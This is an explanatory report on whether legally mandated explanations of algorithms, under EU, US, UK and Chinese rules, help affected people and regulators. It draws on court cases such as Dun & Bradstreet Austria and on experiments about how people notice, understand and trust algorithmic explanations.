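# Do mandated explanations of algorithms help users or oversight bodies?

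## What must be explained, to whom, and what would count as help?

A mandated explanation is information that a law or binding policy requires a company or public agency to give about how an algorithm works or why it reached a particular result. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and elsewhere have placed such duties on lenders, social media platforms, government departments and developers of artificial intelligence (AI). *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), identifies five purposes in the European texts: letting people contest decisions, reducing the information gap between companies and the people they deal with, keeping control of a system's performance, evaluating particular decisions, and opening up public administration. It also lists four audiences: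 the data scientists who build a system, the staff who operate it, the people its decisions affect, and the regulators, judges and auditors who check it. In CERRE's view, an explanation is worth having only if it gives people more control or protects their rights.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its scoring model gave her a low score. She needs to know which facts counted against her, whether the bank has those facts right, whether she could do anything to change the decision, and how to dispute it. The bank's regulator needs to know how often the model turns away people who would have repaid, whether refusals fall more heavily on one group, and whether the reasons in the bank's letters match what the model did. A letter that answered all of the applicant's questions would leave nearly all of the regulator's unanswered. The technical file that the regulator needs would be no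 use to the applicant, who probably has no training in statistics.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that unequal treatment can be invisible in any single case file. The tax authorities used a model to identify possible fraud. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) reports that the model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. The authorities could have truthfully told a family that nationality had raised its risk score, but the family still could not have seen this disparity, because finding it requires comparing flags across many files.

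An individual explanation is an account of why an algorithm reached one result about one person or item. A general explanation is an account of how a system works overall, such as the main factors that rank a feed. (Computer scientists call these "local" and "global" explanations.) Neither can replace the other. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants, and income moves the typical applicant's score by 20 points. A missed payment lowers a score by 60 points, but only 50 applicants have one, so its average effect across all 1,000 is 3 points. A general explanation would correctly rank income first, but it would mislead those 50 applicants about what most affected their scores.

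### Four kinds of duty

American credit law has required individual explanations since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice with the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. Lenders that use complex models have some latitude in how they pick the reasons.

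In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has comparable rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person affected ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how these rules apply to credit scores, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. In such cases, a credit agency can't avoid the rules by replying that it only supplies a number and that the bank or phone company makes the decision.

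Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a second European right. It requires the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, to give an affected person who asks "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than the GDPR right in one respect, because the deployer need only have acted "on the basis of" the system's output, so a human signature on the decision does not remove it. It is narrower in another, because it covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure.

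General explanations go to everyone who uses a service. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what people see. Platforms must name the most significant criteria, explain their relative importance, and list any options users have to change those parameters.

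Some duties require organisations to inform the public at large by describing the algorithms they use in a public database, called an algorithm register. The UK government requires its central departments to publish entries under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), though this requirement is policy, not statute. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems.

A filing goes to an authority, and the public may see part of it or none. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), requires algorithm filings and publishes only part of what it receives. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must assess the risks of their own systems, pay for audits and send the results to regulators. Newer laws require reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

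A single duty can be of more than one kind. When a platform removes a post, the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons, and a version of that statement goes into a public database.

### What the Court required in the Vienna case

The fullest account of what an individual explanation must contain comes from an Austrian dispute over a mobile contract costing ten euros a month. The operator refused the contract to a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. The Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data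 "equal weighting", and that she could not understand from this how it had reached her score.

CK won her case but still did not get an explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to do so, saying the agency had already met its obligation, although the agency had supplied nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again. The second court noticed that the information the agency had sent her showed *very good* credit standing, while the assessment used to refuse her had treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

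That court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed four items: the personal data that went into each factor (date of birth, address, sex and so on), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data earned the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of other scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

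In February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives a person a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. (The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used".) The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining this. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

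The court held that neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, as the GDPR requires. It reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that a person who faces an automated decision can give her point of view and contest the outcome, and she cannot properly do either without understanding the reasons. If the company had sent CK its equations, it would have disclosed a great deal without helping her challenge the decision.

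The expert had asked for the formula and the comparison scores so that somebody could verify the agency's account, but the short, plain explanation the judges described does not allow that. The referring court had asked whether the person must be able to check the explanation's accuracy. The judgment gives her a right to check that her personal data are correct and to have the agency explain why the result it communicated differed from the one behind the refusal, but no general means of testing the explanation itself.

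An authority or court is better placed to check an explanation. If a company believes that an answer would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The applicant therefore gets an account she can follow, and the body with the power to demand the formula can find out whether that account is true, although Vienna's conduct showed that it may not do so.

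### Which duties apply in December 2026

The GDPR right, the American notice duty and Article 27 of the DSA are in force. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but these were still under negotiation the following summer, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

It is harder to say when the AI Act's requirement took effect. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. About three weeks earlier, lawmakers signed the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the omnibus does not name it among the postponed provisions, so going by the wording, it has applied since August.

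But the right covers only decisions based on a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk has been postponed until December 2027. A refused applicant could argue that the annex identifies the systems well enough to invoke Article 86 today. The opposing argument is that no system is legally high-risk until the rule applies, so the right does not yet cover any decision. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the new dates, does not address the question. The second reading has practical support because manufacturers' duty to give deployers the information they would need for an explanation has also been postponed to 2027. For now, an applicant is safer relying on the GDPR.

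The same doubt hangs over the EU database, since the duty to register also depends on the high-risk classification.

| Kind of duty | Recipient | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual explanation | The person affected | US adverse action notice | In force |
| | | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | In force, on request |
| | | AI Act Article 86 | In force on its wording; doubtful in practice before 2 December 2027 |
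| General explanation | All users | DSA Article 27 | In force |
| Register entry | The public | UK ATRS | In force for central departments, as policy |
| | | EU database of high-risk AI | Doubtful before 2 December 2027 |
| Filing | A regulator | China's algorithm filing | In force |
| | | DSA risk assessments and audits | In force for the largest platforms |

### What has to go right for a user

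A duty in force is only a beginning. For an explanation to help the person who receives it, six things have to happen.

1. The organisation issues it. The European individual rights mostly work on request, so someone who does not suspect an algorithm may never ask.
2. The person notices it. An account of a platform's ranking factors sits in the terms and conditions, where few people look.
3. The person understands it.
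4. It is accurate, which means that it names the factors that in fact produced the result.
5. It is usable: it points to something the person can correct, change or dispute.
6. The person acts on it, and someone on the other side responds.

Even specialists find explanations of algorithms difficult to understand. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a credit decision. Some showed how much each input contributed to the model's output, and others gave similar cases with a different outcome. The experts found them hard to follow and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study is limited evidence on its own because it rests on nine questionnaires and six interviews, but there is little reason to expect ordinary applicants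 to understand the same explanations better.

Some of the steps conflict. CERRE describes a permanent trade-off between ease of understanding and completeness, because simplifying an explanation means leaving out details, some of which matter to some readers. It adds that transparency under the GDPR has at times turned into box-ticking. Official guidance can have the same problem. State and colleagues quote an example from European data protection authorities of what to tell a refused loan applicant. It includes a statement that the lender regularly tests its scoring methods "to ensure they remain fair, effective and unbiased". An applicant can understand that statement but can't check it, and it gives her nothing to dispute.

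Usability also depends on what she wants to do with the explanation. Suppose the lender gives her the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested and tells her that she would have passed had she been ten years older. That is clear and may be accurate, but it does not help her get the loan. It could still be very useful as grounds for a discrimination complaint.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so losses compound. For illustration, if four in five people got past each step, about a quarter would get past all six (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). A high score on one measure, such as the share of readers who say that an explanation was clear, is therefore weak evidence that it helped. Inaccuracy does more damage than this calculation suggests, because an explanation that is clear, persuasive and wrong can lead people to fix the wrong thing or drop a good complaint, while one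 that nobody reads leaves them no worse off. If CK had believed what the agency sent her, she would have thought her credit was excellent.

### What has to go right for an oversight body

An oversight body is a regulator, auditor, court or parliament with power to inspect or correct the use of an algorithm. Journalists and campaign groups, who lack that power, are watchdogs. An oversight body needs five things, and the amended AI Act gives an example of how each can go wrong.

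1. The duty covers the right systems. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new start date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged could stay outside.
2. The content is informative. Companies may decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and so escapes the main rules. The Commission proposed to stop registering such systems. Lawmakers refused, as the law firm Sidley reported in *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations*, but they trimmed the entry, and one of the two items they deleted was the company's short summary of why it considers the system not high-risk.
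3. Someone can check it. Here the omnibus keeps a route open. The company must still document its assessment, and national authorities can ask for it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents too, through the authority that supervises the market.
4. The body has staff who can read it. The omnibus calls for the Commission to give its AI Office adequate resources and enough permanent technical experts, in a recital that is subject to the budget. At national level, the Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that only a handful of member states had notified their contact points for the Act, a year after the deadline for designating authorities.
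5. The body has the power to act on what it learns. Even a strong regulator can run into limits here. When the Commission obtains information from a large platform under the DSA, it may use it to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same holds in reverse.

The two lists differ most on checking. An applicant largely has to trust that an explanation is accurate, while a regulator can test it if it has the formula, the data and somebody to run them. A filing that contains only the company's own description therefore wastes the regulator's main advantage. The lists also differ on brevity, because an examiner would want the detail that makes an explanation useless to CK.

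Here too, one failure can undo the rest. A complete and truthful filing achieves little if the office has no staff to read it, and expert staff can do little about a system that no one had to declare. In Vienna, the enforcing authority closed the matter even though it had a final court order and the company had disclosed nothing further. The judgment in Luxembourg came more than five years after that first ruling and still left the Austrian court to decide what the agency had to tell her.

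Explanations can also help people who never read them. A lender that must state its reasons may drop a factor it would be embarrassed to name, and a journalist who reads an algorithm register can raise concerns on behalf of thousands of people who have not heard of it. These effects are harder to measure than whether a reader understood a notice, and they still require that the explanation be accurate and that someone be able to tell whether it is.

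## Do people notice and understand the explanations they are given?

People who receive an explanation still have to notice and understand it. Researchers measure this by recording whether people looked at the explanation, asking whether they feel they understand the system, or testing them on how it works and what it will do next. Many studies rely on people's own ratings, which is risky because someone can ask for explanations and never open one, or can read one carefully, feel well informed and then do only slightly better than chance on a test.

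### Wanting explanations and looking at them

Blendle, a Dutch company that sold single news articles, gave each user a personal selection every day. Ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues (2017), in *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?*, asked 541 users whether they would find it useful to know why Blendle had picked an article for them. Of the 120 who replied, 65 said yes, 24 said somewhat, 26 said no and 5 did not know. People who answer a questionnaire about explanations probably care about them more than most, so interest among all users may well be lower.

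The researchers then ran a 24-day trial on the live service. They split all of Blendle's users at random into two groups and gave one group reasons such as "Because you often read about" a certain topic. That group's rate of opening articles was 0.33% higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.77). If the reasons had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about three times in four.

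The researchers' explanation is that few users looked at the reasons. A reason appeared only when a user moved the cursor over a small "i" icon, and only 9.8% of the users in the group saw one during the trial. Among users who opened an article, about 1% had seen the reason for it in the preceding two minutes. The reason users saw most often was the one for the editors' daily picks, which were not personalized.

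The trial is therefore good evidence about whether people notice explanations, but it tells us little about how explanations affect the people who read them. Only a tenth of the group saw the reasons, so even if everyone who saw one had opened 10% more articles, the group's average would have risen by about 1%, which would be easy to miss. Ter Hoeve and colleagues accept that a more prominent design might have changed the result. Their questionnaire had shown people reasons printed on the article card, but for the trial they chose the smallest possible change to the site.

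Making explanations more prominent helps only up to a point. In *f-RecX*, a framework for designing the short texts that accompany recommendations, Al-Hazwani, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2025) found that about one explanation in three went unread and that the best length was around 20 words.

These are low-stakes settings. A refused borrower has a reason to read her letter, so she may be less likely to ignore it than a news reader is to ignore an icon. The Blendle result is more relevant to general explanations, such as the ranking factors in a platform's terms and conditions. Finding these takes more effort than moving a cursor, so readership is unlikely to be higher than Blendle's.

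Research for the British government suggests that people know this about themselves. In *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), the research firm BritainThinks reported on several weeks of online tasks and video discussions with members of the public, 32 of whom completed the whole process. Participants considered algorithms used in parking, recruitment and policing. Most began with little idea of what an algorithm was, and some gave supermarket self-checkouts as an example of computer-assisted decision-making. Almost none knew that public bodies used algorithms.

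After learning more, the participants wanted public bodies to publish every category of information about their algorithms. They did not expect to read it unless something went wrong for them. They assumed that experts, such as journalists and researchers, would go through it on their behalf and raise any concerns. One woman over 65 said she would not be particularly interested in how an algorithm worked, but that the fullest information must be available to people who think they have been treated unfairly.

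BritainThinks and the participants turned this into a two-tier design. People affected by an algorithm would get a brief, active notice, such as a sign or a letter, telling them what the algorithm is, what it is for and where to ask questions. Everything else, including the data, the risks, the human oversight and the technical details, would be on a website for anyone who looked for it. The firm expected the website alone to do little to inform the public, since few people would know to look for it. A group of 32, chosen for variety, cannot show how common these views are, and people's predictions about their own behaviour are weak evidence. But these participants gave the unflattering answer that they would not read the details, which matches what Blendle's users did.

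People can also describe in some detail the explanations they would like. In *This is Transparency to Me*, Luria (2022) worked with 30 American social media users to design reports on recommendation algorithms. The participants wanted a general description of the system with a concrete example ("you are seeing this because you follow" a certain brand), and they disliked stock phrases about improving the user experience. They also wanted to be able to change what the algorithm did with their data. The study did not test whether such reports would teach users anything.

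### Feeling informed and being informed

People tend to overestimate their understanding of how complicated things work, such as bicycles and tides, and lower their estimate when they have to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who had received explanations of an algorithm.

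The participants acted as private lenders. Each saw a table of 16 loan requests with their predicted risks of default, and coloured shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could also view more requests and test invented borrowers. They then described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. At each stage they rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people did this with a researcher present and 107 alone online.

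The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 on average after seeing only the predictions, and at 4.75 after seeing the explanations. On the eight-question test they took afterwards, they averaged 2.66 correct answers, and the supervised group averaged 2.85. Both averages are at most one question higher than the 1.86 expected from guessing.

The online participants were still confident after answering the test questions, with an average rating of 4.63. The average fell to 3.64 only after they saw their marks, below its level before they received any explanation. Over the whole procedure, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings. People who get an explanation from a lender or a platform never see a mark, so they would not normally find out if they had misunderstood it.

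Everyone saw the explanations before the test, so the study doesn't show how many questions people would have got right without them. The test was also demanding. Participants had to infer a model's general behaviour from individual explanations, whereas a borrower who wants to know why a lender refused her does not need to predict its decisions about other people. Ordinary borrowers would probably not have done better on the test, though, because the online participants all had university degrees and the supervised group came from a university mailing list.

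*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it helps to give people a simpler model and show them how it works. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and only some participants could see the formula, with the dollar value it gave to each fact. The researchers made sure the models gave the same price in nearly every case, so that any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

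Participants guessed each of the model's predicted prices before seeing it. People who could see the two-fact formula guessed best by a clear margin, so a simple, visible model improved understanding as measured by this test. Seeing the eight-fact formula did not help in the same way, and in the first two experiments the people who saw it made the largest errors of any group.

Better prediction did not help people catch mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula had all the information they needed to spot this, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see the formula. The second experiment, which scaled prices down to ordinary American levels, gave the same result.

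Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout, and two further experiments support this. When participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model, those who could see the formula corrected the model's estimates better than in the earlier experiment. A line of text pointing out that an apartment was unusual helped participants more than the formula did, and it almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

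The closest recent test of a legal notice comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) showed 8,860 adults five imaginary credit card applications, each with a message from the lender about how an algorithm had helped it decide. Two of the decisions were right. In the other three, the algorithm had used incorrect data, relied too heavily on one fact, or ignored a fact that mattered. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

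The researchers wrote the lender's message in four versions, which the annex to *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces:

- a data list, with all six facts available to the algorithm, the average for past applicants and the source of each fact;
- a factor list, with only the facts that the algorithm had considered, how important each one was and whether it helped or hurt;
- a combination of the two;
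- the combination plus the exact rule, for instance that the lender accepts anyone with no debt collections and no late payments in the past two years.

People who received more information about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident judging its decisions but, on average, judged them worse. The plain data list produced the best judgements overall. This is a problem for existing law, because the factor list, not the data list, is the version that most resembles an American adverse action notice.

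No version was best at everything. The data list helped people challenge faulty reasoning but made incorrect data harder to spot. Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Errors may stand out less in a longer message, and people who learn the algorithm's rule may check whether the lender followed it rather than whether the rule is any good. The European Court of Justice wants an explanation to let people both check their data and contest the result, but these findings suggest that one text may not do both well.

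Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results show how the four messages compare with each other but not whether any of them is better than no explanation. The participants were also judging invented finances, whereas a real applicant knows whether she has ever missed a payment and would probably notice a false entry more often than they did. In another respect the test was easier than a real application, because every participant had the message on screen and was being paid to read it.

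### Who benefits from an explanation

Explanations sometimes improve tested understanding. Wang (2026), in *Is explanation the cure?*, a University of Amsterdam dissertation, reports experiments with a film recommender and a news recommender. The film experiment, published separately as *When recommendations are explainable* (2026), tracked the eye movements of 277 participants. They saw an explanation of the individual recommendation, a general explanation of the system, both, or neither. The combined text said, in essence, that the service had compared the film's features with the viewer's profile and that the film was a 75% fit, which is close to what Luria's participants had asked for. People who saw the combined text felt they understood the most and also scored highest when tested. Adding illustrations did not improve understanding and cancelled the text's benefits for people's opinion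 of the system.

The contrast with Chromik's borrowers is probably due to how much people had to learn. It is much easier to understand that a service matches films to a profile than to work out how seven facts about a borrower combine into a risk score.

People who spent longer looking at the combined explanation also understood more, and Wang concludes that attention accounts for the explanation's effect. That is plausible, but the experiment randomly assigned explanations, not attention, so part of the link may arise because people who find a text easy to follow are more willing to keep reading it.

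The news experiment used a broader population sample and compared the combined explanation with no explanation. Understanding rose on average, but mainly among people who already knew more about AI, were more skilled in using it and had a more positive attitude towards it. Even without an explanation, these people understood the system better than others did, so giving everyone the same explanation widened an existing gap. A representative survey in the Netherlands, also part of the dissertation, found that competence with AI varies with age, education and social position.

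Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Why"*, found a similar pattern in the "Why am I seeing this?" notices on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. They asked 120 participants to rate the notices for clarity, usefulness and other qualities. Participants' knowledge of algorithms affected their ratings more than the platform or the style of explanation did. Participants were broadly satisfied, yet many doubted that the platforms were disclosing everything. These results only show how well participants felt they understood the notices. People who know more about algorithms might rate a notice highly because they learned something from it or because it sounded familiar, and the study can't separate the two. The evidence that explanations favour people who are already well informed therefore comes mostly from Wang's tests.

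If that is right, average results overstate the benefit of mandated explanations. The people whom lenders turn down or welfare agencies investigate are, on the whole, poorer and less educated than the people who take part in online studies, so they are probably less likely to benefit. Lessons in AI would not necessarily fix this. Wang measured competence but did not change it, and people with more of it may differ in other ways that help them understand a text, such as years of schooling.

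### Does mandated disclosure work in general?

Governments required disclosures about mortgages, medicines, privacy and other matters long before anyone required explanations of algorithms. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), and later in a book, that these disclosures usually fail. Lawmakers like them because they cost the state little and few people object. But a disclosure succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Most people do not want to study documents to make decisions. The documents are also too long, and even someone willing to read one could not keep up with the hundreds that arrive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not think plain language is the answer, because a complicated matter remains complicated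 in short words. They would rather people got advice from someone who understands the subject.

The main case on the other side comes from *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared a range of American and international disclosure policies and found that some worked and others did not. In their account, disclosure works when it fits into what people already do. The information has to be short and appear when and where people make a choice, and companies have to notice when customers respond to it. Their model case is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants must post in the window, which a passer-by can use without knowing anything about food inspection.

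Later research has weakened this example. Early studies credited the Los Angeles grades with reducing hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined this in 2019 with better data and did not find the effect. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, and nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same decline afterwards.

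In more recent work for the FCA, Sheth, Hayes and colleagues tested different ways of presenting the cost of credit and found that people could get better at comparing offers without understanding the underlying concepts any better. A good label can help a borrower choose the cheaper of two loans even if she cannot explain how interest works. Participants generally welcomed additional information, but some of it, such as an explanation of how the length of a loan affects its total cost, did little to help them compare offers.

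Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem closer to the truth about long, general explanations of algorithms. Hardly any of Blendle's users looked at the explanations, more detail made people worse at judging apartment prices and credit decisions, and BritainThinks's participants wanted experts to do the reading. Fung, Graham and Weil describe a real exception, but it applies only when people have a choice to make. A woman whom a bank has just turned down is not comparing products, and a grade or label can't tell her whether she has grounds to object.

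Prices are a better fit for this kind of disclosure. According to the law firm Duane Morris, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act now requires a business that uses a customer's personal data to set her price to display this sentence near it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice is short and appears when the shopper is deciding whether to buy, as Fung, Graham and Weil recommend. But unlike a hygiene grade, which lets people compare restaurants, the shopper can't learn from it whether she is paying more or less than anyone else.

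## Do explanations raise trust, and is the trust warranted?

An explanation can make people trust a system more even if it teaches them little. Researchers measure trust by asking people how fair or reliable they find an algorithm, or by recording whether they follow its advice. Neither measure shows on its own whether the trust is warranted. Warranted trust is higher when a system is right than when it is wrong. An experiment can therefore detect it only if the system sometimes makes mistakes and the researchers know which answers are wrong, but several of the best-known experiments include no such mistakes.

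### Dutch experiments with government algorithms

The Dutch police run an online tool for people who think a web shop or seller has cheated them. It assesses each case and advises some people not to file a report. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) described two survey experiments with a mock version of the tool. The full article appeared later as *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025).

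Every participant went through the steps of reporting an online fraud, received the same recommendation, and then decided whether to file the report. Only the explanation differed. In the first experiment, with 717 people, it covered how the tool reaches its advice (a procedural explanation), why it gave this particular advice (a rationale), or both. All three versions raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice, with small differences between them. In the second experiment, with 1,005 people, adding instructions on how to get the outcome the person wanted increased trust a little further. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

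*Increasing trust in the police*, a Utrecht University news article about the first experiment, puts more weight on the content of explanations. It reports that a specific reason had a substantial effect on trust and a procedural explanation only a small one. The police then had Nieuwenhuizen rewrite all the messages in which the live tool advises against reporting, so that each gave a specific reason, such as that the police list the shop as trustworthy or that the buyer has not waited long enough. Under the old wording, 72% of people who received this advice had filed a report anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% of those who saw a specific reason did so. The two figures are not comparable, because the participants were imagining a fraud, while the people using the live tool believed they had lost money.

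The police want fewer pointless reports, and a buyer whose parcel is just late gains nothing by filing one. But if the list of trustworthy shops is out of date, the same advice could persuade a real victim not to report a crime. Everyone in the experiments received the same advice, so the results can't show whether an explanation would help people recognise bad advice.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested the effect of explanation separately from that of access, which means letting outsiders inspect the algorithm. Participants read about either a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and some of the added trust extended to the human official, but the effects were not consistent across the two decisions. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in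 *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*, found that explanation raised trust in China too, but that access also mattered there. FORRT's page on the original study, part of an atlas of replication studies, lists the outcome as mixed.

Access may still be worth requiring even if it does little for public trust, because the people who would use it are experts. The mere possibility of inspection doesn't seem to reassure the public. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) told American adults about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act or about open government data. This tended to have no effect on trust in government agencies or to lower it slightly, although the researchers had expected it to raise trust.

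Professionals may also react differently from the public. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system, with or without explanations. The explanations had no effect on trust. Officers followed the recommendations that matched their own intuition. This protects them from faulty advice when their intuition is good, but it also means they miss useful corrections when their intuition is poor.

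### How much to explain, and to whom

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested explanations on 103 learners in an online course who had a real stake in the outcome, since the grades were for their own essays. Classmates graded the essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient and careless graders. Some learners saw only their final grade, some also saw an explanation of the adjustment, and others saw the final grade, the explanation and their classmates' original grades. Learners then rated how well they understood the grading and how fair, accurate and trustworthy they found it. Kizilcec combined the four ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

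| What learners saw | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and account of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, account and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all learners, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust, but it did matter for those whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves. Their trust was higher when they got an explanation of the procedure, but lower again when they could also see the original grades. Each row covers only 30 to 39 learners, so the exact scores are uncertain.

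Kizilcec suggests that the original grades confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. But a student who wants to contest a grade needs the original grades, because they show how the adjustment changed her grade. The account of the procedure described the adjustment as a correction for bias, which is reassuring and hard to dispute. Nobody checked whether the disappointed learners deserved better grades, so their lower trust may have been a mistake or a sensible reaction to the evidence.

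In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026), Yuan Sun, Mengqi Liao and two colleagues also tested how expectations affect trust. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, 227 single Americans used an invented dating site that said it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then showed them two, five or ten. When the site showed more or fewer than five, a detailed explanation produced the most trust and the strongest sense of understanding the system. When it showed five, a short explanation worked better.

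These two experiments do not support a simple rule about how much detail to give. Disappointed daters trusted the site more after a long explanation, but disappointed students trusted the grading less after seeing more detail. The type of detail may explain the difference, since the students received evidence about their own case and the daters received more about how the algorithm worked. The dating site had no real matching system, so greater trust in it could not have been warranted.

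### Explanations with no content

In a well-known psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For a small job, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said only that she had to make copies. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect with a mock nutrition app. ("Placebic" explanations have the form of a reason but carry no information.)

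Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw how the app would use the details to calculate calories and nutrients, and how certain each recommendation was.

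Two people in the group without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Eight people who saw empty explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six who saw real ones.

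This study had ten people per group, all with a background in information technology, so it shows that the effect can occur but is a poor guide to its size. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, report a similar effect on satisfaction among people learning chess tactics from a computer. Their empty explanation was that a move was "the most advantageous", and their useful one was that a pawn attacked the king and rook at once. They argue that researchers should compare a new explanation with an empty one, because almost any explanation looks good compared with none.

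Other experiments found that poor explanations made people less willing to trust or follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who received bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI. In a University of Twente thesis, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust, and that a system's accuracy affects trust more than whether it provides explanations.

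These results are compatible because an empty explanation gives readers nothing to disagree with, while a nonsensical one conflicts with what they can see for themselves. In both cases, readers react to how reasonable the explanation sounds, which may have little to do with how well the system works. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed this with image-classification software in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. People underestimated the software's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurately it had classified the images they saw.

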